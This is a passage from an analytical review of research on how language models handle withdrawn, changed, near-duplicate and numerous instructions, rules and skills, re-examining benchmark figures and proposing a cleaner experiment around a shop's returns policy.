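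A model can also apply the new instruction and still mention the old one. *AFVE-Bench* (2026) measures such leftovers in revised texts. The shop's model might write that store credit lasts "45 days, no longer 30". The customer gets the right answer, but the outdated limit appears once more in the context window.

### Withdrawn instructions

The clearest evidence that instructions still affect behaviour after they lapse comes from *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026). A user asks a model to write a program that includes several extra empty functions, each with its own name. After some unrelated messages, the user withdraws the request for one of these functions but not the others. The withdrawn request is nearly identical to several that still apply. A separate program then checks whether the final code contains the function that the user no longer wants.

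Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when there had been two such requests, 23.8% when there had been five, and 40.3% when there had been eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never did so in about 600 attempts each. The small model's errors appeared immediately after the withdrawal and didn't become more common as the conversation went on. Each added request increased both the load and the number of similar instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

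In a separate comparison, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal reduced the error rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of about the same length had no detectable effect. Replacing the conversation with a list of only the requests still in force eliminated the error in 378 usable runs, but the rate at which the model produced code the checker couldn't read rose from 0.2% to 6.0%. As with the revoked facts, removing the outdated text worked better than adding a warning about it.

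Someone still has to list the instructions that currently apply. In an example from *StateWise* (2026), a user asks for a summary in bullet points, adds a 100-word limit, and later drops the bullets. After a digression, the user returns to the summary and expects the word limit to hold. Deleting everything before the last change would remove that limit.

### Changes of mind

The stronger models Zhu tested correctly handled a plainly withdrawn request, but recent models make mistakes when the change affects a larger task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. For example, a user buying four bags might propose buying two instead. In one version the user accepts the change, in another rejects it, and in a third asks neutral questions about the original number.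 A fourth version has no interruption.

Average accuracy was 55.4% without an interruption, 51.0% with neutral questions, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. An accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.55 points, but only 1.12 points more than neutral questions did, so most of the loss occurred even when the extra conversation introduced no competing value or instruction. Rejected changes lowered accuracy by 3.63 points more than neutral questions did.

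The content of the errors is more direct evidence of interference. Among tasks that models completed without the interruption but failed after the user accepted a change, 31% of the wrong answers contained the old requirement. When the user had instead rejected the change, 60% contained the rejected proposal. That proposal came later than the requirement it displaced, so the advantage of earlier items in Chattaraj and Raj's test doesn't extend to every kind of change.

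Results also varied between models. On the mathematics tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 77% without an interruption to 64% after an accepted change and 62% after a rejected one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65%, 69% and 65% in the same three conditions. On the programming tasks, Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% after neutral questions alone but stayed at 88% after an accepted change. With only about 100 tasks in each area, small differences mean little, but the 30-point drop shows that scores can fall sharply even without a competing requirement.

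*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports a larger drop for a single model. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of mathematics problems when it received each one whole, and 80.5% after six changes during a conversation. Only two of the six changes were revisions. The others revealed new details or switched to a related task, so not all of the 18.5-point drop can be attributed to outdated information. When the researchers varied each kind of change separately, accuracy fell with all three.

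### Telling near-identical passages apart

Many of the failures with plain values come from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer models do much better on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one of several near-identical passages in a long conversation. Both MRCR and PI-LLM require the model to use order to tell items apart, but PI-LLM removes most of the surrounding text. On the PI-LLM project page, Cog4LLM's *Proactive Interference (PI)*, the researchers argue that similar items lower accuracy even without that text.

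The hardest common version has eight similar passages in up to a million tokens. CodingFleet, a software site, collected scores from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra supplies the two most recent:

| Model | Score near one million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

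*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the same figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Its successor did much worse, which CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty, so a newer model isn't always better at this. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of MRCR, which made their published scores hard to compare. However, the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra is too large for small differences in the test to explain.

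A model with a high MRCR score could still fail in the shop's case, because MRCR specifies which passage to return and none of the passages is out of date. A customer who asks about opened headphones won't say which version of the policy to use, so the model also has to recognize that the owner's message replaced the earlier line.

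## Do models pick the wrong one among similar rules, tools or skills?

Models choose wrongly more often when the alternatives resemble the right choice. The best evidence is on skills, which are written procedures an agent can load when needed. The evidence on rules is weaker because most of it comes from real rulebooks, where similarity varies along with many other things.

In the tests of changing instructions, the competing instruction was usually out of date. The tests below use alternatives that are all current, like the shop's two returns rules, and the model has to work out which one fits the case.

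### Salary rules in basketball

*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 816 problems about airline baggage fees, US income tax and player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA). Each prompt contained all the rules for its domain, so the models had to pick out the relevant ones. In a typical basketball problem, the model was given some teams' finances and a proposed trade or signing, and had to decide whether the move broke a rule.

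For each rule, the researchers measured precision (how often the rule was relevant when a model applied it) and recall (how often a model applied the rule when it was relevant). The averages across rules were:

| | Airline | Basketball | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 10 | 54 | 31 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low precision in basketball to similar rules. Four of the five rules with the lowest precision have alternatives that cover the same situation under different conditions.

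One example involves two exceptions to the NBA's salary cap, which limits how much each team can spend on players. A team above the cap can sign a player under the Non-Taxpayer Mid-Level Exception, while a team below it has to use the Mid-Level Exception for Room Teams. Team C had a payroll of $140 million, just under the cap of $140.588 million. The model correctly noted that Team C was below the cap, but then applied the exception for teams above it.

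The right exception caps the first-year salary at about $8.0 million, and the wrong one caps it at about $12.8 million. If Team C offers $7 million, both rules permit the contract and the error goes undetected, as with some requests under the returns policy. If the team offers $10 million, the model approves a contract that the right exception forbids.

If the model's stated reasoning is accurate, its error was a recombination. But it could have settled on the wrong exception before it looked at the payroll, which would make the error a substitution. The wording of the right rule may have contributed, because it mentions the wrong exception by name to say that a team below the cap can't use it.

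### How much of the difference is similarity?

The gap between basketball and the other two domains is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because the domains differ in more than the similarity of their rules. Basketball also has the most rules, and its problems come from human annotators instead of a program.

The scoring also differed. GPT-4o read the models' answers and recorded which rules they had used. For airline and tax problems, it filled in a form that followed the steps of the correct calculation. For basketball problems, it decided whether the answer had applied each of the 54 rules. The second procedure could easily record an irrelevant rule, but the form may have had no place for one. This might explain why every model had a precision of exactly 1.000 on airline and tax problems at every difficulty level. Even Llama 3.1 70B had perfect precision on the airline problems,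 although it solved at most 1% of them without a worked example.

The researchers also treated a whole table of baggage fees as one rule, but split similar basketball provisions into separate rules. If a model confused two similar entries in the table and read the fee for the wrong route, the scoring would treat this as a mistake in applying the right rule. Perfect precision on airline problems therefore doesn't mean that the models never confused similar fees.

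The list of the five least precise rules is also hard to interpret. Four of the five have close alternatives, but many of the other 49 basketball rules seem to have them too, and Zhou and colleagues don't say how many. If most do, four out of five isn't surprising.

Omissions were a bigger problem than wrong choices. On average, models applied a basketball rule in only 31% of the cases that called for it. Some of these omissions may not be real, because the annotators listed every rule that a careful person would consider, and a model might consider a rule without mentioning it. How often a model applied a close alternative instead of the right rule would be a more useful measure of interference. The researchers could have calculated this, because they recorded which rules each answer used, but they report only the separate averages.

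Giving the models a worked example sometimes caused new errors. Without an example, the models never applied the rule about how much of a team's salary space a free agent takes up. After seeing it in an example, they applied it in 23% of the cases that called for it, but only 20% of their uses were correct. The example made the rule more noticeable but didn't teach the models when it applied. The harm varied by rule. The same example included a rule about contracts for players over 38, and 76% of the models' uses of that rule were correct.

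Zhou and colleagues also ran a test much like the gift-wrapping one. To the easiest tax problems, they added either irrelevant tax forms that contained only zeros or the same amount of meaningless text. The extra forms significantly lowered accuracy in all the models, while the meaningless text made little difference. This is good evidence that irrelevant rules do more harm than length alone. However, the extra forms weren't near-duplicates of the forms the models needed. The prompt also told models to calculate every blank field, so the extra forms may have lowered accuracy by adding work.

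All six models date from 2024, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, was already better at choosing rules. Its precision on basketball problems was 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Merged rules in newer models

Much newer models still have trouble working out which rules a case requires. In *RuleTrek*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models folders of rule documents and case files to solve 240 problems in six domains, including tax, cybersecurity and games. In one part of the test, the models had to list the rules a problem required and explain how those rules were related. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest on this part, with 62.5%.

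In one game scenario with separate rules for fast, normal and slow travel, models often merged the rules. This is the closest any of these studies comes to reporting recombination in a rulebook. A model that merges the three rules may lose the conditions that distinguish them and end up with a rule that isn't in the rulebook.

But a merged entry in a list could also be a summary. A person might write "travel pace affects movement" and still apply all three rules correctly. The models were instructed to keep distinct rules separate, so merging them was an error in the test, but not necessarily a sign of confusion. Yuan and colleagues present the case as an example and don't count how often merging happened in other scenarios.

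GPT-6.1-Sol scored 72.0% on the game problems when it had to find the rules itself and 69.2% when the researchers gave it a verified set. This suggests that mistakes in listing rules don't always lead to wrong answers. If confusion over which rules applied had been the model's main difficulty in games, the verified set should have helped.

The researchers also classified GPT-6.1-Sol's failures across all six domains by the first error that decided the outcome. In 54.9% of them, the model had the relevant evidence but chose an incorrect set of rules. This category includes both sets that lacked a rule and sets that contained the wrong one. The percentage is also a poor guide to how many problems better rule selection would have solved. With the verified rules, the model's overall score rose only from 55.3% to 60.4%, recovering about a ninth of the points it had lost, so many problems that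 failed at rule selection would probably have failed later anyway.

Models can also confuse similar rules that they learned in training instead of from the prompt. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on US and Chinese public policy and noted that factual errors often involved answer options with similar meanings. For example, models confused the Chinese regulatory terms *jiān dū* and *jiān guǎn*, which both refer to forms of supervision. This is weak evidence of interference because the researchers describe only a few errors and didn't compare similar options with dissimilar ones. Even without interference, a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will probably choose the most plausible alternative.

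### Adding one or two competitors

To test similarity properly, a researcher has to add competitors deliberately. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, did this with a library of artificial skills. An agent usually chooses a skill from its name and a short description, much as it chooses a tool (a program it can call). Li's prompt gave the model a task, such as adding some numbers, and a list of skills like this one:

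- Calculate Sum: Add all numbers together and return the total.
- Write Email: Compose a professional email.
- Extract Names: Identify and extract all person names from text.

The model had to reply with only the identifier of one skill. Li started with 5, 10, 15 or 20 distinct skills, then added zero, one or two competitors for each. Each competitor had a description similar to the original skill's, and Li counted a choice as correct only if the model picked the original.

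With no competitors, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill every time, even with 20 skills. Adding one competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7% to 30%, depending on the model and the number of skills, and adding two lowered it by 17% to 63%. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o mini 37%.

Adding competitors also makes the library bigger, so the most useful comparison holds its size at 20:

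| Library of 20 skills | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 distinct skills | 100% |
| 10 skills with one competitor each | 70–82% |

Both rows have the same number of options, so the lower accuracy in the second must come from the options themselves. This matches the first prediction, that errors rise with similarity when the number of rules is fixed.

The second competitor's effect fits the predictions less well. The attention formula predicts that the first competitor does the most harm, but judging by the ends of Li's ranges, the second did at least as much. This could mean that models tolerate some competition before they fail, although the ranges combine several library sizes, and the second competitor also made the library larger.

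### Were the wrong choices really wrong?

The main weakness of Li's experiment is that some competitors may have been correct answers. According to the text, competitors perform a different operation, such as calculating an average instead of a sum, but the appendix lists "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers" as competitors for "Calculate Sum", and "Draft Email" as a competitor for "Write Email".

GPT-4o mini's score of 37% is close to the 33% it would get by choosing at random among three equivalent skills. GPT-4o scored 70%, well above chance, so something about the original skills made it prefer them. They may have matched the wording of the task more closely or come earlier in the list.

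If most of the competing skills were equivalent, the experiment is more like the restated requirement in the shop's policy than its two returns rules. It would show that the model's choice varies among skills with the same meaning, which would matter only if those skills led to different actions. Li didn't run the chosen skills, so the results don't show how often a wrong choice produced a wrong outcome.

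Li's other main experiment increased the size of the library from 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills, then fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with the formula

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy halves, and γ controls how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. With 200 skills, (200/91.8)^1.72 is about 3.8, so the formula gives 0.97 / 4.8, or 20%.

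Li describes this as a capacity limit similar to those in human thinking, but also suggests that larger libraries do worse because they contain more similar pairs. The way Li built the library makes the second explanation quite plausible. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five skills each, and smaller libraries were random samples of the 200. Suppose that a model always finds the right category but can't tell the skills within it apart. In the full library, it would be right one time in five, which is 20%. A random sample of 20 skills covers 16.5 categories on average, so the model would be right 16.5 times out of 20, or 83% of the time. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

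| Skills in the library | Li's fitted curve for GPT-4o mini | Guessing within the right category |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns are similar enough that confusion within categories could account for nearly all of the decline. The agreement might still be a coincidence, because Li doesn't report which wrong skills the models chose. Counting errors within and between categories would show whether it is, and would also test the prediction that models pick the most similar item when they err.

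The amount of text had no clear effect. Li added the full procedure for each skill to the prompt, in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens, and accuracy was about the same for all three. In a library of 150 skills, the procedures totaled roughly 4,500 tokens in the shortest version and 45,000 in the longest. Because each procedure was specific to one skill, the longer versions may also have given the models a little more information to tell the skills apart.

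### Similar skills from real libraries

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar effect with real skills and stronger models. The researchers hid the skills needed for a task among 50 others that were either unrelated to the task, from the same domain, or highly similar to the right skills. Models could search the library and read the full documents before choosing, whereas Li's test gave them only one-line descriptions.

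The researchers scored each choice with a measure called F1, which is twice the number of right skills chosen, divided by the number chosen plus the number needed. If a task needs one skill, a model scores 1 for choosing it alone. If it also chooses a wrong skill, it scores 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. It scores 0 for choosing only a wrong skill or nothing at all. The average scores were:

| Model | 50 unrelated skills | 50 highly similar skills |
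|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Skills from the same domain did less harm than highly similar ones but more than unrelated ones, a gradual effect like the one in McGeoch and McDonald's word lists. The number of skills was constant, so this is the strongest evidence that similarity itself makes selection harder. It also avoids some of the doubt about Li's competitors, because Zhu and colleagues designed their similar skills to be unsuitable for the task. Their examples are two versions of a compliance checker, and scripts whose triggers differ only by a small business condition.

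F1 doesn't show which kind of error the models made. GPT-5.5's score of 0.59 could mean that it chose the wrong skill in about two tasks out of five, or that it always found the right skill but added one or two similar ones. The second error is less serious if the agent later ignores the extra skills. The researchers mention both kinds of error but don't give separate counts for this experiment.

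Models also performed worse when they had many skills to choose from. GPT-5.5's F1 score had fallen noticeably with about 55 extra skills in the library, while Opus 4.7 reached the same point at about 195. With 50,000 extra skills, GPT-5.5 scored 0.33 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.46. A real library of that size is bound to contain many close matches, so these figures don't isolate the effect of quantity. The reported rates at the largest sizes are also all multiples of 10%, which suggests the researchers used very few tasks.

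Wrong choices didn't always lead to failure. In a separate experiment, agents carried out whole tasks with either only the right skills or the right skills plus five others, three of which were similar and two unrelated:

| Model | Selection score: right skills only | Selection score: five added | Task success: right skills only | Task success: five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 96% | 80% | 76% |
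| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 78% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 44% | 18% | 14% |

Gemini's selection score fell by 20 points, but its success rate fell by only 2, which is probably one task out of 50. An agent may load the wrong skill, notice that it doesn't fit and try another, or it may complete the task without following the right skill closely. Someone who checked only final results would miss most of these wrong choices. The experiment had no condition with five unrelated skills, so it can't show how much of the declines came from similarity.

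GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no longer the strongest models. Newer models do much better on MRCR, the test of near-identical passages, so they may also be better at choosing between similar skills. However, the newer models tested in *RuleTrek* often chose the wrong sets of rules, although that test didn't vary how similar the sets were.

### When the model chooses nothing

Li's prompt required the model to choose a skill. A real agent can also ignore its library and do the task its own way, which is a common failure. In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents libraries of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills. One skill was right for the task, and any others were chosen at random. The agents saw only each skill's name and short description until they opened it.

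Agents used the right skill less often when the library grew from 1 skill to 10, but further growth made little difference. In most failures with larger libraries, the agent didn't open any skill. It rarely opened the wrong one, and when it did, it usually chose a skill like "software-architecture", whose broad description overlapped with those of other skills.

This seems to conflict with Li's results, but the two experiments gave models different options and different competitors. Randomly chosen skills are mostly unrelated to the task, so agents often had no close competitor to choose by mistake. The few wrong choices occurred mainly where descriptions overlapped, which is where interference should cause them. The experiment had no condition with deliberately similar skills, so it doesn't show whether close competitors would produce more wrong choices, more omissions, or both.

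The tasks also gave agents different reasons to use a skill. Zhu and colleagues selected tasks that are very hard without the right skill. On their test tasks, strong agents succeeded 16.8% of the time without it and 67.6% with it. Han and colleagues found that a skill improved results only if the agent followed it fairly well. Agents that followed a skill poorly did worse than they did with no library, so ignoring the skills was sometimes better.

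How often an agent ignores its skills depends partly on the software around the model. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in 65% of runs in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 did so about 97% of the time in both. Each model had the same skills available in both agents, so the fact that an agent often ignores its skills doesn't necessarily mean that the skills interfere with each other.

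Similarity can also make an agent use a skill when it should use none. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't need its procedure. Agents sometimes opened the skill anyway, mostly for requests that involved documents. Among the six models tested, those that followed skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at avoiding them on unsuitable ones.

Most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested showed more restraint, usually declining to select a skill when the library contained only related but unsuitable ones. Zhu's team asked the models directly which skills applied, if any, whereas Han's agents were working on a task and had to notice that a skill didn't fit. A customer-service model works more like Han's agents.

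### Which errors can these tests detect?

The tests differ in the errors that they allow a model to make and in the errors that they count:

| Test | Omission | Substitution | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (rules) | Counted, but includes rules the answer didn't mention | Not counted separately from other irrelevant rules | Visible only in individual answers |
| Yuan and colleagues (rules) | Combined with other rule-selection errors | Combined with other rule-selection errors | One example, no count |
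| Li (skills) | Not allowed by the prompt | Counted, but some competitors may be equivalent | Impossible |
| Zhu and colleagues (skills) | Combined with substitution in F1 | Combined with omission in F1 | Not measured |
| Han and colleagues (skills) | Counted | Counted | Not measured |

None of them measures how often models recombine similar instructions. A model choosing from a list can only pick whole skills, so it can't join the first half of one to the second half of another. It could do so later, while carrying out the task with two similar skills loaded.

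Agents may have confused similar skills in the experiment with five added skills. Zhu and colleagues scored how well agents completed the key steps of the right skill. When the other skills were available, this score fell from 80.0% to 71.8% for GPT-5.5 and from 86.5% to 77.2% for Opus 4.7, but rose from 72.6% to 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where scores fell, some agents may have replaced steps from the right skill with steps from a similar one, skipped steps, or never opened the right skill. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to trace each step an agent took back to the skill it came from.

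## Is similarity the cause, or are there simply too many instructions?

A prompt that contains similar instructions usually contains many instructions, so a model that applies the wrong one may be failing for a reason other than similarity. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real AI agents, shows how the possible causes occur together. Its instructions average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. Adding a constraint to such a prompt also makes it longer, gives the model more to do, and may create a conflict with something already there. The model might also misread the new constraint even if it were the only one.

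### The number of instructions

Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested the largest numbers of instructions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. The literature review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* summarizes the results. The best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given 500. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily or dropped steeply from the start. When the number of words was high, most errors were omissions.

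These results show that the number of instructions matters, but IFScale could hardly have detected a substitution. Every word on the list is required, so a model that writes one listed word in place of another has followed one instruction and omitted the other. The task also gets harder as the list grows, because the model has to fit all the words into a coherent report. IFScale rejects answers that only list the words and asks again.

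*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) combined up to ten instructions about the form of an answer, such as avoiding commas or writing a set number of paragraphs. According to Kutomanov's review, GPT-4o followed an instruction 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when there were ten. Its chance of following every instruction fell from 94% to 21%. If GPT-4o had still followed each of the ten instructions 94% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would have followed all ten in 0.94^10, or 54%, of its answers, so more than half of the drop to 21% can be explained by there being more instructions to fail.

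Some instructions are also hard to follow together. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five other style rules. Those rules included adding a licence notice and a description of the function, and a long line in either would break the limit. The model may have failed because the rules made each other harder to follow, rather than because six rules were too many to keep track of.

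### Rules with nothing in common

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov gave each word-replacement rule a different word to replace, so that following one rule never makes another harder to follow. A program picks these words at random, so they aren't systematically similar. GPT-4o mini still made more errors as the list of rules grew.

The experiment covered 642,430 replacements, enough to separate the effect of the list's size from the effects of the text's length and the word's position. Each time the list doubled, the odds of a correct replacement fell by about a third. A replacement with a 95% chance of being correct would drop to about 92% after one doubling and 89% after two. Rules near the end of a long list also did worse than the first few.

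Kutomanov combines these effects into an "instruction capacity" of about 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy. The figure of 37 comes from adding up the position penalties of all the rules on the list (about 11 in log-odds), as if they all applied to a single replacement. It therefore isn't the longest list that GPT-4o mini can follow with 95% of its replacements right. In the easiest conditions (a short text, few replacements and the beginning of the answer), the fitted log-odds of a right replacement are 18.8, and 95% accuracy requires about 5.0. A list of 37 rules lowers the log-odds by about 2.2, and being last on that list lowers them by about 0.6 more. That leaves 16, so the fitted formula predicts almost no errors. The capacity figure may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that a policy with more than 38 rules is too long.

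How often the rules applied mattered more than how many there were. With eight rules and a text that used only the eight words they covered, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right. When the text used 64 different words, only eight of which had a rule, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. IFScale and the tests by Harada and colleagues resemble the first case, because every instruction applies to every answer. The returns policy is closer to the second, because a customer with opened headphones needs one rule and the model only has to avoid applying the others. A policy with 40 such rules is probably much easier to follow than 40 instructions about the form of one answer.

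Shared triggers can't explain why longer lists caused more errors in Kutomanov's experiment, but the rules could still have interfered with each other. They all have the same format, and Kutomanov suggests that each rule may make later ones harder to apply, but notes that this needs a separate test. The scoring can't show whether this happened, because it marks each replacement only as right or wrong and doesn't record where a wrong word came from.

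Models do seem to mix up unrelated rules. Dipankar Sarkar found that GPT-4o mini applied rules to words that none of them covered. A model can therefore apply the wrong rule without any obvious similarity, so a substitution doesn't prove that similarity was the cause. The evidence for similarity would be stronger if the wrong words came mostly from rules with similar triggers, such as "cab" and "cap". Random lists probably contain a few such pairs by chance, and Kutomanov has published the prompts and answers, so other researchers could check.

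### Conflict between instructions

Two instructions can be hard to follow together even if they don't contradict each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* gives the example of writing at least 300 words without repeating any, and measures this difficulty with a conflict score. The researchers gave the model each pair of instructions from a prompt on its own and counted the answers that broke at least one of the two. They then added up the counts for all the pairs and divided by the number of instructions in the prompt.

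The results for Llama 3.3 70B are below. The third column, which isn't in the paper, is the average score divided by the number of other instructions each instruction is paired with.

| Instructions in the prompt | Average conflict score | Score per partner | Correlation with compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.23 | −0.46 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 0.23 | −0.42 |
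| 10 | 2.03 | 0.23 | −0.37 |

The score rose as prompts grew because each instruction had more partners. The score per partner hardly changed, so the average pair was no harder in the longer prompts. The score would have risen in the same way if none of the pairs conflicted, so the rise does not support the researchers' conclusion that conflict partly explains why compliance falls as prompts grow.

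The score also counts failures on instructions that are hard on their own. If a model breaks each of two unrelated instructions 12% of the time, it will break at least one in about 23% of its answers, which is roughly the score in the table. Testing each instruction by itself would show how much of the score comes from the combination. In the study by Harada and colleagues, when each requirement appeared alone, GPT-4o met some every time but met the one for a specific character count only 62% of the time.

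With two instructions, the pair and the full prompt contain the same instructions, so the conflict score nearly repeats the test it is supposed to predict. This makes the correlation of −0.79 less impressive. The correlation for ten instructions, −0.37, is more informative, and means that the score accounts for about 14% of the variation in compliance between prompts. The researchers suggest that the score doesn't account for more because some conflicts involve three or more instructions, such as limits on words, sentences and words per sentence, and because models may also struggle with the number of instructions itself.

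A model can also do worse when the instructions are clearly compatible. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had already solved, described five features of its successful answer, such as length and method, and added these descriptions to the prompt as instructions. Although the model's first answer had solved the task and met all five instructions, the model often failed on its second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems again but only 85.0% of the questions that required it to combine several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of the programming tasks again.

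The added length accounts for some of this. Six models failed an average of 10.6% of the mathematics problems when the researchers added the instructions, and 5.4% when they instead reworded the problems to be equally long. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with either change, because the researchers kept only tasks that a model had solved once, and a model that solves a problem by luck may fail it the next time even if the prompt is identical. The difference between the two rates still suggests that extra instructions can do harm without conflicting with the task or resembling each other.

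Interference could also raise a conflict score. If a model often confused the two returns rules, its score for that pair would be high even though the rules are logically compatible. The method could therefore be a useful starting point for measuring interference, if someone also tested each rule alone and compared the pair with pairs of unrelated rules.

### Extra work and a disordered prompt

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on mathematics problems, chains of facts and a symbol puzzle, keeping each problem the same while changing the rest of the prompt. Some prompts added a second task, such as counting how often "the" appeared in the prompt. Counting lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 88.3% to 82.2%.

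A demanding task can also make a model follow its instructions less reliably. According to Kutomanov's review, Avni Mittal found in 2026 that models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had other work to do. A customer-service model that has to look up an order, work out a date and write a polite reply might therefore misapply a rule that it would apply correctly if it had nothing else to do.

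Mixing up the text lowered accuracy more than adding extra work did. Gupta and colleagues gave the models ten mathematics problems and asked for the answer to one. When they mixed the sentences of all ten problems together, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, even though the sentences were unchanged and each was labelled with its problem. Parts of different rules may similarly end up side by side in a policy that several employees have added to over the years. If a model then joined the wrong parts, the result would look like a recombination caused by similar wording, when the layout had caused it.

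The study also changed how similar the other problems were while keeping their number fixed, which is the comparison that matters most here:

| Task | Accuracy with dissimilar problems | Accuracy with similar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Chains of facts | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Symbol puzzle | 52.3% | 21.0% |

The symbol puzzle may be weaker evidence for similarity than it seems, because the question may have had no clear answer. A model is given five sets of examples, each following a hidden rule such as "add an exclamation mark", and must apply the right rule to a new pair. When the sets cover different topics, the topic shows which set the new pair belongs to. When they all share a topic but the other four follow different rules from the target, little seems to show which set is right. The average score was 21%, close to the 20% a model would get by choosing a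 set at random.

The mathematics result is more convincing because the question does identify the problem. In one example, the model must work out how many scones Julia has left. The similar problem is about Julia's cookies, and the dissimilar one is about a sports player called Gavin. Similar problems lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points in the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, but by 1.5 points in Qwen3-14B. In the chains of facts, the names in the question were enough to find the right chain, and accuracy rose slightly. Similarity may therefore do little harm when the request contains a word that appears in only one rule.

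Gupta and colleagues also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about legal contracts. The average score fell from 74.4 to 47.5 as the prompt grew from one passage to 50. The researchers chose the extra passages at random from other contracts, which suggests that quantity caused the drop. Similarity may also have contributed, because contracts reuse the same kinds of clauses and some of the random passages probably resembled the right one.

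### Misreading a single instruction

To tell the two returns rules apart, a model has to notice the difference between "opened" and "unopened". If it can't do this reliably, it will make mistakes even when the policy contains only one of the rules. Dong and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2026). They wrote several close variants of each prompt, by rephrasing it, changing the form of a requirement or adding a distraction, and gave a model credit only if it succeeded on all of them. GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but it scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test. The largest drop for any model was 61.8%.

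Requiring success on every variant makes the drop look larger than the typical effect of rewording. A model that independently passed each of five variants 96% of the time would pass all five only 82% of the time. But the failures happened with only one version of the instruction in the prompt, so they can't be interference between two versions. In a real policy with near-duplicate rules, some of the same failures would look like confusion between the rules.

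Deleting the competing instruction would expose these failures, because they would continue without it. The shop could also keep only the line about opened items and ask the model about an unopened pair of headphones. The model should say that the policy doesn't cover them. If it offers store credit, it has misread either the rule or the request.

### A test that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of similarity, an experimenter would have to change only the wording of the conditions that trigger the rules. Suppose a shop's policy has 20 rules, each with a condition, its own remedy and its own time limit. The remedies are arbitrary codes, so the model can't guess them from what shops usually do. Each customer's message matches exactly one rule, and the model must report that rule's remedy and time limit.

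A program can then work out the right answer and trace each part of a wrong one to its rule, which separates substitutions, recombinations and omissions. The experiment would compare four versions of the policy:

| What the policy contains | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The relevant rule alone | Errors here mean that the model misread the rule or the message |
| The relevant rule and meaningless text | A further drop comes from length |
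| The relevant rule and 19 unrelated rules | A further drop comes from the number of rules |
| The relevant rule, 5 near-duplicates and 14 unrelated rules | A further drop comes from similarity |

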